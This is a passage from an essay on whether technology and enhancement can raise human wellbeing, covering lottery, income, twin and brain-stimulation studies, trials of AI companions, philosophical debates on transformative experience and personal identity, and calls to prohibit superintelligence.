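All of this assumes that a 7 on the ladder means the same thing in every decade. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that it probably does not, because the top step is the best life possible for you, and what is possible has changed. A man in 1959 might have chosen 7 because he had a steady job and a refrigerator. His granddaughter might have a much better life and also choose 7, because she can imagine so much more.

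Prati and Senik estimate how much the meaning of the ladder's steps has changed by comparing how people rated their lives in a given year with how people later rated that same year. The later ratings presumably reflect the ladder as people had come to understand it. If those ratings are consistently lower, and bad memory does not fully explain the gap, the meaning of the steps has probably shifted. After correcting for this, Prati and Senik find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, along with health, education and income.

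The same method suggests that the surveys can miss disasters. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had invaded in between. Their corrected wellbeing scores were lower in 2023 than in 2018.

Prati and Senik acknowledge that adaptation explains the flat American figures just as well, and that nobody has managed to separate the two explanations. People may have become harder to please, or they may be happier but rate their happiness by a stricter standard. The corrected figures therefore depend on the assumption that standards changed. They are still a good reason not to treat flat surveys as proof that progress failed to make anyone happier. But a transhumanist who relies on this reply can't then use steady scores as evidence that people aren't becoming less happy, because a civilisation that was slowly making everyone miserable might produce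 the same scores.

### Lottery winners, then and now

Lotteries avoid some of these difficulties, because they make a few people richer by chance while everyone around them stays the same. In 1978 the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of the Illinois lottery with 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things, such as talking with a friend.

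The lottery winners in this study reported being happier than the paraplegics, though people often retell it as showing that they were no happier. The difference between the winners and their neighbours was not statistically significant, but the study included so few winners that it could have missed even a large effect.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) ran a much better test in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. They surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and received 3,362 responses. They could compare each winner with players who had had the same chance of winning the same prizes, so luck alone decided who got more. The cover letter did not mention lotteries, and the researchers published their analysis plan before seeing any answers.

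They also converted the results of earlier studies to the same scale, the effect of winning $100,000 in standard deviations. The table includes a British study by Gardner and Oswald and a Dutch one by Kuhn and colleagues. Its last column gives the range of effects each study could not rule out, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Study | Winners | Average prize | Outcome | Effect of $100,000 | 95% range |
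| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brickman and colleagues (1978) | 22 | $1.18 million | Happiness | 0.014 | −0.035 to 0.063 |
| Gardner and Oswald (2007) | 137 | $8,800 | Mental health | 2.95 | 0.90 to 5.01 |
| Kuhn and colleagues (2011) | 223 | $22,500 | Happiness | −0.11 | −0.54 to 0.31 |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | 2,585 | $106,000 | Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | 2,589 | $106,000 | Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |

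The British figure is too large to believe, because it would mean that $100,000 moves an average person above nearly everyone else in mental health. When a small study looks for a small effect, only a chance overestimate is large enough to be statistically significant, so the significant results tend to be far too large.

Brickman's estimate of how winning the lottery affects happiness is almost the same as the Swedish study's, but the Swedish study was precise enough to separate happiness from life satisfaction. Winners were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade, so they had not fully adapted. The effect on how happy they said they were was less than half as large and might be zero. The effect on their mental health might also be zero.

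Even the lasting gain is small. On the survey's scale from 0 to 10, $100,000 in winnings raised life satisfaction by about 0.07 points, which Lindqvist and colleagues compare to cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute. Most of the gain seemed to come from feeling better about money. The winners spent their prizes slowly and worked a little less, contrary to the folklore that winners waste their money.

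How good this news is depends partly on your theory of wellbeing. Life satisfaction is closer to what preference theorists care about, while hedonists care more about the results for happiness and mental health.

### Income and mood during the day

A survey taken years after a lottery cannot measure how people feel from moment to moment. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey, which asked yes-or-no questions about how people had felt the day before. They concluded that emotional wellbeing rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau when he asked people how they felt as they went about their lives.

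Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data from 33,391 employed American adults, who had answered messages on their phones asking how they felt at that moment, usually three times a day for several weeks.

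The plateau existed only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, whose mood improved with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. For people in the middle, mood kept improving by the same amount with each doubling of income, and for the happiest 30% it improved faster above $100,000 than below. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because most well-off people answered yes to all the questions about positive feelings, so the survey could not distinguish the happy from the very happy.

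All these differences are small. On a 100-point scale, the typical person in a household earning $250,000 scored about five points higher than the typical person in one earning $15,000. In the earlier Gallup data, having about four times the income made about as much difference as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache. The researchers also make clear that they measured associations, and being cheerful may itself lead people to earn more.

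Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the misery money does not relieve may come from things like heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. That fits Pearce's view that better circumstances alone will not make everyone happy. It is also consistent with a simpler proposal, to treat people's depression without altering everyone else's brain.

### How fixed is a person's mood?

Evidence for a hedonic set point comes largely from twins. In 1996 the psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen reported on the happiness of 2,310 twins born in Minnesota, some of whom had answered the same questions again years later. A twin's later score had a correlation of 0.50 with her own earlier score. It had a correlation of 0.40 with her identical twin's earlier score. Lykken and Tellegen treated the first figure as a measure of how much of happiness is stable, and estimated the share of this stable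 part that is due to genes as

$$\frac{0.40}{0.50} = 80\%.$$

In a 1996 twin study, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated that genetic differences explain about 80% of the variation in the part of happiness that stays the same for years. They remarked that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller, a conclusion Lykken later withdrew. The 80% estimate applies only to that stable part and comes from a small number of retested pairs. Meike Bartels pooled many twin studies in 2015 and estimated that genetic differences explain about 36% of the variation in wellbeing at a given time.

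Set points for happiness also change. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener followed Germans for 17 years and reported in 2005 that the life satisfaction of about a quarter of them had changed significantly between the first five years and the last five.

The comparison with height is more encouraging than Lykken and Tellegen intended. Genes explain most of the variation in height within rich countries, but South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, because they grew up with better food and medicine. Heritability estimates measure how much of the difference between people is genetic under present conditions, so they don't limit what different conditions, or different genes, could do.

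The twin studies support Pearce's claim that biology strongly influences mood, but they give less support to his plan for choosing cheerful embryos. In 2016 Aysu Okbay and colleagues searched the genomes of nearly 300,000 people and found only three variants reliably linked to wellbeing. Each explained about 0.01 per cent of the differences in wellbeing between people. If a cheerful temperament depends on thousands of such tiny influences, parents choosing from a few embryos can expect to make little difference to their child's temperament.

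### A woman without anxiety and a man with a dial

A rare mutation can have a much larger effect. Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation at 66 that most patients find very painful. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues reported that she lacks part of a gene called FAAH-OUT and also has a common variant of the neighbouring gene, FAAH. FAAH normally breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis, and Cameron has unusually high levels of it. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

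Cameron's life shows that a person can reach her sixties with almost no anxiety, marry, bring up children and hold a job. Her good mood has not worn off, so at least one form of raised wellbeing seems to last. It has also had drawbacks. She has often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her skin, her hip had badly deteriorated before anyone found out, and she tends to forget words and lose her keys.

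Cameron's case alone cannot show that the mutation would do the same for anyone else. Doctors noticed her because she needed so little pain relief, and learned only afterwards how free of anxiety she was. They might never have learned of someone with the same mutation who died young of an unnoticed injury. It is also unclear how much of her temperament comes from these two genes rather than from her other genes and her upbringing.

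In 2012, researchers at Pfizer reported that a pill that almost completely blocked FAAH relieved pain no better than a placebo in patients with arthritis of the knee. Taking a pill for two weeks is very different from having a mutation for a lifetime, so the trial does not prove that Cameron's genes are irrelevant. But a happy person's chemistry may be harder to copy than to identify.

The same year, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and colleagues published *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, about a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and doctors had to reset the current after replacing the battery. The science writer Lone Frank describes the session in *The Pleasure Shock* (2018). At one volt he rated his happiness at 2 out of 10 and his anxiety at 8. At four volts his happiness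 was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At five volts he felt fantastic but nearly out of control, and his anxiety rose to 7.

They settled on three volts, which made the patient feel roughly normal. The next day he asked for a little more, because he wanted to be happier over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, partly because he thought the patient should have room for ordinary ups and downs.

The case shows that a change in the brain can lift someone's mood within minutes while nothing else in his life changes. But one extra volt brought the anxiety back, so more stimulation is not always better. The case doesn't show how he would have felt after a month at four volts. In describing the biological case for adaptation, Prati and Senik note that reward circuits respond to overstimulation by reducing their dopamine receptors, so he might soon have needed five volts to feel as he had at four. His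 request is also hard to interpret. He may have learned what a good mood was like and sensibly wanted it back, or the stimulation itself may have made him want more of it.

Antidepressants are the mood intervention with the best evidence. In 2018 Andrea Cipriani and colleagues combined 522 trials, covering 116,477 patients, and found that the drugs relieved depression better than placebos by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. That is roughly eight times the effect of $100,000 on the Swedish players' life satisfaction. The two outcomes are not really comparable, but the contrast helps explain why people who want to reduce misery are interested in the brain. All the patients had depression, and most of the trials lasted only about eight weeks, so they don't show whether a drug could make healthy people happier for years, which is what Walker and Pearce hope for.

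### Company on demand

AI companions give people a new kind of control over their circumstances. Users can talk to a chatbot at any hour, don't have to support it in return, and can switch it off. If control makes people happier, lonely people should benefit from AI companions.

AI companions seem to make people less lonely in the short run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment in which people talked with a companion chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on four of the seven days they were clearly less lonely afterwards than people in a comparison group. They had also underestimated how much it would help. But ratings taken straight after a conversation don't show whether the relief lasts.

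The benefit was much harder to find over three weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. This was not because people gave up, since both groups kept to the routine on more than six days a week. After one week and again after two, the chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect with other people. This could mean that the conversations made company more appealing, or that the users felt a lack of it.

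A larger trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed nearly a thousand people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or talk to the chatbot, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything they liked. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, spent less time with others and depended on it more.

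Headlines often presented that finding as the result of a randomised trial, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and someone having a lonely month may well talk to it more. The trial also could not compare having a chatbot with having none, because every participant had one.

The trials count against the idea that loneliness will disappear once everyone can have company whenever they like. They do not show that companions are harmful, but they were too short to detect friendships fading over years. Better companions may reduce loneliness more. It may also matter to people that a friend chose to come despite having somewhere else to be.

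### From small changes to radical ones

Critics are on firm ground when they say that money and convenience add little to daily happiness in countries that are already rich. Suppose we take the Gallup figure of 0.3 points for each doubling of income and apply it to a high-income country, where the average is 6.7 out of 10. Reaching 10 would take

$$\frac{10 - 6.7}{0.3} = 11$$

doublings, which would make everyone about two thousand times as rich. Even that is optimistic, because the figure comes from comparing people within a society. If much of the benefit consists in having more than the neighbours, a whole civilisation cannot get it. The Swedish lottery has the same limitation, since a winner becomes richer both absolutely and relative to everybody else.

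Some changes can make people lastingly happier, contrary to the critics' stronger claim that people adapt to everything. Lottery winners stayed more satisfied for over a decade, some countries have become happier, and Jo Cameron's calm has not faded. Transhumanists can also fairly say that adaptation is something the brain does. If a technology changed how the brain adapts, studies of how people with ordinary brains respond to good fortune would be a poor guide to the people who used it.

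But that argument does not justify confidence. If ordinary evidence does not apply to radically altered minds, neither does the evidence that cheerful people have good marriages or that people can live without anxiety and avoid disaster. The effects of small doses can also be a poor guide to the effects of large ones. A researcher who had tested the German patient only between one and four volts would have wrongly predicted that five would be better.

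People may also change what they do once control becomes easy. A woman who feels lonely has a reason to ring her sister. If a device could remove the feeling in a second, she might not ring, and after twenty years she might have no one to call if the device broke. A trial lasting a few weeks could not detect this, because relationships survive a few weeks of neglect.

A long trial of a mood-raising drug would settle more than another survey of income. Researchers would choose a drug already known to be safe and recruit healthy volunteers whose usual mood was slightly below average. They would give the drug to a random half of the volunteers for ten years, and ask both groups how they felt several times a day for a few weeks each year. They would also ask everyone to rate their past lives again, and use Prati and Senik's method to check whether people had changed how they used the scale. Spouses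 and friends would report separately on whether the volunteers noticed other people's troubles and kept in touch.

After five years, the researchers could switch some of the volunteers to a placebo without telling them when. If those people's mood fell while the others' stayed high, that would suggest the drug was still raising the set point. The volunteers would have known both moods for years and could say which they preferred. If most of them wanted to go back on the drug, and their families agreed, it would be hard to argue that raising people's moods was bad for them. If the families wanted them off it, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

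## Whether we can judge lives we cannot yet imagine

Nobody can yet compare a human life with a posthuman one from experience, the way volunteers who took a mood-raising drug for years and then stopped could compare their moods on and off it. The first person able to make that comparison might have changed so much that we would hesitate to trust her verdict. So anyone who claims that a radically changed life would be better has to say whether they are judging by our current standards or by those of the people we would become.

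### The choice to become a vampire

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of a book on transformative experience, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, and you would gain immortality, great strength and new senses. You would also have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens. All your friends have become vampires. They tell you that they would never go back, but that they can't explain to a human what it is like.

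Normally you would choose by imagining each option, judging how good it would be to live that way, and allowing for how likely each outcome is. Paul thinks you can't decide whether to become a vampire this way, for two reasons. You can't imagine being a vampire, so you can't put a value on it. Becoming one would also change what you care about, so even if you could put a value on it, you would have to choose between your present preferences and the vampire's.

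We may not know what an experience will be like even if it won't change who we are. For example, someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people adore and others find repulsive, can't choose between durian and pineapple by asking which she likes better. According to Paul, having a first child raises both problems, because nobody knows beforehand what it is like to love that particular child, and parents often come to care about different things.

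Your friends' enthusiasm for being vampires is weaker evidence than it seems, because they now have vampires' preferences. Paul (2019), in *Transformative Experience*, adds that vampires have a reputation for being manipulative, and that the bite may have distorted their psychology. We would have the same reason to doubt posthumans who recommended their way of life, even if they were honest.

Paul's solution is to ask instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become, however it turns out. If you value discovery enough, you can rationally say yes.

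Few philosophers have accepted this. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, points out that many normal people, himself included, do not care about this kind of discovery. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, reports two further problems. If the unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything you know about the choice, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. And a taste for discovery cannot help you choose between two new lives, because both would be discoveries. Someone deciding between a vastly greater intellect and a vastly greater capacity for joy would face this second problem.

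### What we can learn beforehand

In *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, Cath (2022) argues that knowing what an experience is like comes in grades. A soldier who has been to war has gold-standard knowledge of it. Someone who has only read soldiers' memoirs has bronze-standard knowledge. An ambulance officer who reads the same memoirs has silver-standard knowledge, because she can connect them with her experience of treating people in shock.

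Paul argues that you know what an experience is like only if you have had it, and that you can judge its value only if you know what it is like. Cath replies that only gold-standard knowledge requires having had the experience, and that silver or bronze knowledge may be enough to judge roughly how good it would be. He adds that even people who have had an experience rely on a faded memory of it. Paul accepts that a woman who has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye can sensibly decide whether to go again, although what she imagines is much less rich than the holiday itself. If a rough picture drawn from memory is good enough, one drawn from similar experiences might be too.

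Cath concedes that this reply fails for someone who lacks a whole sense. The reply therefore works better for the early part of Bostrom's story of gradual transformation than for the end. Most people have had a morning when they thought unusually clearly, which gives them silver-standard knowledge of having a somewhat better mind, but nobody has such knowledge of a faculty that no human has ever had.

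But you may not need to know what an experience is like in order to choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a box, invented by the philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, that gives a good experience to everyone who looks inside, though none of them can describe it. It would be reasonable to look. Bykvist similarly argues that you need only a well-supported estimate of how likely you are to enjoy the new life. Suppose you rate your present life at 60 out of 100, and good evidence suggests that 80% of new vampires rate theirs at 90 and the rest at 20. The expected rating is

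$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 20 = 76,$$

which is better than 60, even though you have no idea what those lives are like from the inside.

This calculation assumes that you resemble the people who have already changed. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, in which half of all mothers find childbirth miraculous but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural cannot assume that she has a 50% chance of finding childbirth miraculous. The first people to try a radical enhancement would probably be those who most wanted it, so their reports would be a poor guide for anyone more reluctant.

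People are also bad at predicting how they will feel, but perhaps no worse when the change is transformative. Villiger cites Mathony and Messerli's 2022 analysis of many earlier studies, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes roughly as well as their feelings about familiar ones. Cath notes that the predictions were inaccurate in both cases. The finding removes one reason for singling out transformative choices, but it gives us little reason to trust what we imagine about posthuman life.

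### Whose preferences count?

The second problem is that becoming a vampire would change our deepest values. The average of 76 comes from vampires' ratings of their own lives, and a human might rate the same lives at 10. Bykvist thinks this change is the real difficulty, and that Paul puts too much weight on our ignorance of what the new life feels like. Bykvist seems right, because the problem would remain even if we could foresee everything.

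Paul gives the example of a woman who loves her life without children and thinks of herself as essentially child-free. Suppose all the evidence shows that, if she had a child, she would come to think parenthood far better. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that she should weigh the preferences of her different selves together. Say she rates a childless life at 80 and would continue to do so if she stayed childless. She rates parenthood at 20 now but would rate it at 100 as a parent. If her present self gets a share $w$ of the weight, the value of parenthood is

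$$20w + 100(1-w) = 100 - 80w,$$

which is more than 80 only if $w$ is less than a quarter. These figures are invented, but they show that the answer can depend entirely on the weights, even when everybody agrees about the facts. Paul objects that this method treats a woman's future self like a third person whose interests she must balance against her own. It also assumes that a parent's 100 and a childless woman's 80 are on the same scale.

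Giving all the weight to the later self's judgment would justify any change that makes people approve of having changed, including the engineers' edit that made the woman love sweeping her courtyard. But giving all the weight to the present self's judgment is also unattractive, because a person with bad values could then never have a reason to acquire better ones.

Some transhumanists appeal to a standard that belongs to neither self. Blackford discusses Ted Chu, who argues in a 2014 book that humanity's purpose is to advance the evolution of the cosmos by creating new kinds of being, and that human happiness matters only as far as it serves this purpose. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt a goal that serves nothing they already value, and doubts that it makes sense to speak of a purpose that binds us regardless of our desires. Even if some values are objective, Chu would still need to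 show that advancing cosmic evolution is one of them.

### Would choosing enhancement be irrational?

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's argument to enhancement. By a rational choice they mean one that a person can expect to serve her own values. Slightly shortened, their argument runs:

1. A choice is rational only if the person considers enough relevant information.
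2. Nobody can get enough of that information about a transformative experience before having it.
3. Some enhancements are, or lead to, transformative experiences.
4. So in some cases it can be impossible in principle to make a rational choice to enhance oneself.

They illustrate the first premise with a game show. You can take either a fluffy orange box that makes a vague noise or a shiny purple one that makes a loud noise, and one of them contains much more money. The colour and noise don't indicate which box has more money, so you have no reason to prefer either, though nobody would call you irrational for picking one.

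The premise also weakens the case for refusing enhancement, because someone who can't put a value on the enhanced life can't say that her present life is better. Lyreskog and McKeown answer that a person who refuses at least knows what she is getting and how she feels about it. That is a good reason to refuse if she wants security or has a lot to lose, but it doesn't show which life is better.

They defend the second premise with the "overview effect", the profound change in outlook that many astronauts report after seeing Earth from space. Astronauts have described it for decades, yet it seems to change later astronauts just as much. It does not always make them happier. Buzz Aldrin, one of the first people on the Moon, came home to find "no project worth pouring myself into" and struggled with alcoholism for years. Reading such reports can't replace the journey, but it would help a trainee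 decide whether to go. So the premise is plausible if "enough" information means enough to know what the experience is like, but doubtful if it means enough to choose sensibly.

The third premise is easy to accept for the cases Lyreskog and McKeown have in mind, such as an IQ of 500, empathy as strong for all humanity as for one's own family, or the merging of several minds. They don't claim that most enhancements are like this, and a pill that helped you remember names would not be. A treatment that stopped ageing is harder to classify. It would barely change you overnight, but Villiger describes "cumulative" transformations, in which many experiences together change a person though none does so alone. Three hundred years of life would probably change you in this way.

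The conclusion is that a person's reasons can't settle whether to choose a transformative enhancement. This is weaker than the claim that the choice is irrational, which would mean that it goes against her reasons. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that someone whose main aim was to explore new states of mind could rationally choose such an enhancement. They also doubt that anyone should ban them on these grounds, since we don't ban parenthood or trips to the Moon. Their argument works well against transhumanists who claim that reason requires us to become posthuman, but it has much less force against those who see becoming posthuman as a gamble that some people may reasonably take.

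### Values that allow for change

Blackford largely agrees with Agar that we should judge radical enhancement by our present values, but thinks those values already include some openness to changing them. People train as doctors or join the army knowing that this will alter their priorities. Changing our values would clearly be bad by our present standards only if those standards required that our values never change, and few people believe that.

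This is a reply to critics who treat any change of values as a loss, but Blackford does not think it settles the question of radical enhancement. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to a role she has seen other people fill, while a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is having an adventure, with no particular result in mind. Blackford thinks radical enhancement would for now be a dangerous adventure because it is "doubly unknown": it would transform people, and nobody has yet been through it, so there are no mentors or self-help books to consult.

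Blackford concludes that people must reach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, pausing to assess their situation and decide what to do next. Each group of people who changed a little could then serve as role models for the next group.

### Ten approved steps

Love often changes people gradually. A woman is not transformed by smiling at a new acquaintance, or by having coffee or dinner with him, but after thirty years together she may be living a life she could not have imagined at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether each small step towards a transformation could be rational even if making the whole change at once would not be.

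Suppose a woman can enhance her mind in ten steps. Each step adds 10 points of understanding but reduces her closeness to the people she loves, by one point at the first step, two at the second, and so on. At first she thinks a point of closeness is worth three points of understanding, but each step lowers that value by 0.3. The table shows how she judges each step when she takes it and how she would have judged it at the start.

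| Step | Closeness lost | Value of a point of closeness to her now | Net gain by her standard now | Net gain by her first standard | Running total by her first standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | −2 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −8 | −3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −11 | −14 |
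| 8 | 8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | −14 | −28 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.6 | 4.6 | −17 | −45 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 7.0 | −20 | −65 |

She approves of every step when she takes it. But by her original standard, she should have stopped after the third, and from the sixth onwards she is worse off than if she had never started. By the end she no longer cares about closeness and counts the whole change as a gain of 100.

So approval at each step does not show that the first woman had reason to want the result. Small steps do not always lead to this problem, however. If each step had reduced closeness by only one point, the whole series would have been a gain of 70 by her first standard, even if her values had changed just as much. The drift in the table requires both changing values and growing losses of closeness.

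The first woman's standard might also be the worse one. People often come to care less about something because they understand it better, as most adults do with the quarrels they had at school. If closeness came to matter less to her because she learned something that would have persuaded her at the start, her later judgment deserves respect. But if the treatment simply weakened her attachments, her approval is a side effect of the treatment and not evidence in its favour.

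### Steps across generations

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, tries to avoid such losses by spreading enhancement over many generations. He accepts much of Agar's case against radically enhancing adults, but argues that it applies only when someone changes a great deal within one life. He proposes that people receive some enhancements before birth or in infancy, and that nobody go far beyond the abilities they had at about the age of two. After enough generations, people would be radically enhanced compared with us, but none would have lost a settled character or a marriage through enhancement.

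Each generation would decide whether to continue. Brennan says people should stop if, at some point, the only enhancement available is a radical one. He also thinks long pauses would help them notice an approaching "tipping point", at which one more moderate step might have drastic effects.

This protects individuals well, but the drift in the table could still happen, with a new generation in each row. Nobody would remember the closeness people once had, so nobody would miss it. People also could not have agreed to the steps they received as infants. A right to stop would not reverse the drift, because people at the sixth step would use that step's values to decide about the seventh.

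Brennan concedes that humanity as a whole might lose something. Our descendants might take as little interest in our books and discoveries as we take in the culture of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species. He accepts this loss as part of progress, and adds that people could stop if they found they were becoming worse off. But they would have to notice, and the table shows how a change could seem like an improvement at every stage to the people living through it.

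### If the changed person is not me

A posthuman life might be so different from mine that the being living it would not be me. Its happiness may then be good without being good for me. I might still want it to exist, as a parent wants her children to be happy after her death. But it would be odd to regard giving up my own life for its sake as self-improvement.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will destroy his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He will survive in the ordinary sense, with the same body and many of the same memories, but he doubts that he has any reason to look forward to being the rich man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rebecca Chan makes a similar point about religious conversion. A non-believer may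 gain nothing from the believer's eternal happiness if faith would first replace the goals and preferences that make her who she is.

Agar calls this sort of concern an "evaluative interest in identity". A future life can be mine and still be worth less to me, because the things I care about have gone from it. If so, the loss may come in degrees. Suppose a woman feels 10% less stake in her future after each of ten steps. Her stake in the final life is

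$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

so that life would have to be nearly three times as good as her present one to be worth as much to her now. That is a high price but not an impossible one, especially if Pearce is right about how good moods could become.

We should treat intuitions about identity with some caution, though. In studies the encyclopedia describes, people treated moral character and personality as most central to who someone is, and saw changes for the worse as more drastic than changes for the better. If we tend to say "that would no longer be me" about changes we dislike, the worry about identity may partly be that dislike restated rather than a separate reason for it.

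More extreme technologies raise the question of whether the person would literally survive. According to *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* (2024), the later stages of becoming posthuman require uploading, or gradually replacing the nervous system with artificial parts. If a machine scanned a woman's brain, left her unharmed and started a blissfully happy copy, she would be no happier than before. It's hard to see how destroying her brain during the scan would make the copy's happiness hers. Gradual replacement seems less like dying, since she would be awake and talking throughout, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for her to survive.

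Brennan addresses this issue directly by imagining that most people have become radically enhanced. Someone left behind might want to catch up all at once, although this could end her existence as the person she was. He would let her "psychologically euthanise" herself, after the same kind of assessment that some countries require for voluntary euthanasia. He may be right that this should be her decision, but allowing her to make it is very different from the usual promise that enhancement will make us better off.

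### What would make judgment easier

Paul's vampires can never become human again, which is a large part of why their offer is so hard to assess. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested making such choices less abrupt and easier to undo, as couples do when they live together before marrying. A person might try a greater capacity for joy for six months, return to her old state for six months, and answer the same questions during both periods.

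| When enhanced, she prefers | After returning, she prefers | What this suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The enhanced life | The enhanced life | It is probably better for her, unless she merely craves it |
| The enhanced life | Her old life | Each state favours itself, and the question of whose standard to use remains |
| Her old life | Her old life | It is probably worse for her |
| Her old life | The enhanced life | She may have forgotten what was wrong with it |

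The first and third results would be much better evidence than the vampires' testimony, because she would be giving the same answer in both states. People would still need to check that her memory was reliable. Someone who had once had a much greater intellect might remember delighting in a proof that she could no longer follow.

Some changes cannot be tried and then reversed. Nobody can live for three hundred years to see whether it suits her and then return to being eighty, and children enhanced before birth would have no earlier state to return to. For such changes, the best evidence would come from people a little further along. For example, a woman of 130 could tell people of 90 a good deal about what to expect.

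Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that people considering a transformative enhancement should have others help them decide, as prospective parents and dementia patients often do. Before the first step, a person could also tell these helpers what she would not be willing to give up. At every later stage, they could remind her of what she said and compare her life with her original one as well as with her life the year before. She could still say she had been wrong, but she would have to explain to people who knew her then what she had learned since.

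## Whether to refuse, delay or go forward in steps

A woman who alters her own mind can ask friends to remind her what she first cared about, but there is no one outside a civilisation to do the same for it, so the decision falls to governments, AI companies and whoever can influence them. People who think the objections have merit still disagree about what to do. Each of the four main answers depends on assumptions about altered lives and about what would happen during a delay.

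| Answer | What it assumes about altered lives | What it assumes about waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | They would be worse, or nobody can make the risk of pursuing them small enough | A ban can hold everywhere, and the world is safe enough without the technology |
| Delay | They could be very good | Each year of waiting removes more risk than it adds |
| Go in steps | Nobody yet knows which kinds would be good | Somebody can keep the options open without abusing the power to do so |
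| Go ahead | They would be much better than what most people have now | Waiting costs more than it saves |

The answers overlap. A ban that lasts until certain conditions are met is a delay if they are eventually met, and otherwise a refusal.

### Refusal

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. According to the institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want nobody to build superintelligence until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the project.

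The Future of Life Institute lists eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. By July 2026, 71,390 people had signed. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, as writing that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

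A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their definition includes systems that match human cognitive performance, not just those that greatly exceed it.

The signatories' preamble lists fears of extinction, economic obsolescence and lost freedom, dignity and control, along with the hope that AI tools will bring health and prosperity. None of this implies that posthuman life would be bad, so a transhumanist who hoped to live to five hundred could sign it. An AI could meet the first condition and then, at its owners' request, put everyone into constant bliss. Only the second condition lets people reject a future because they would not want to live in it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence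 For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement with the proposal and 5% support for the status quo.

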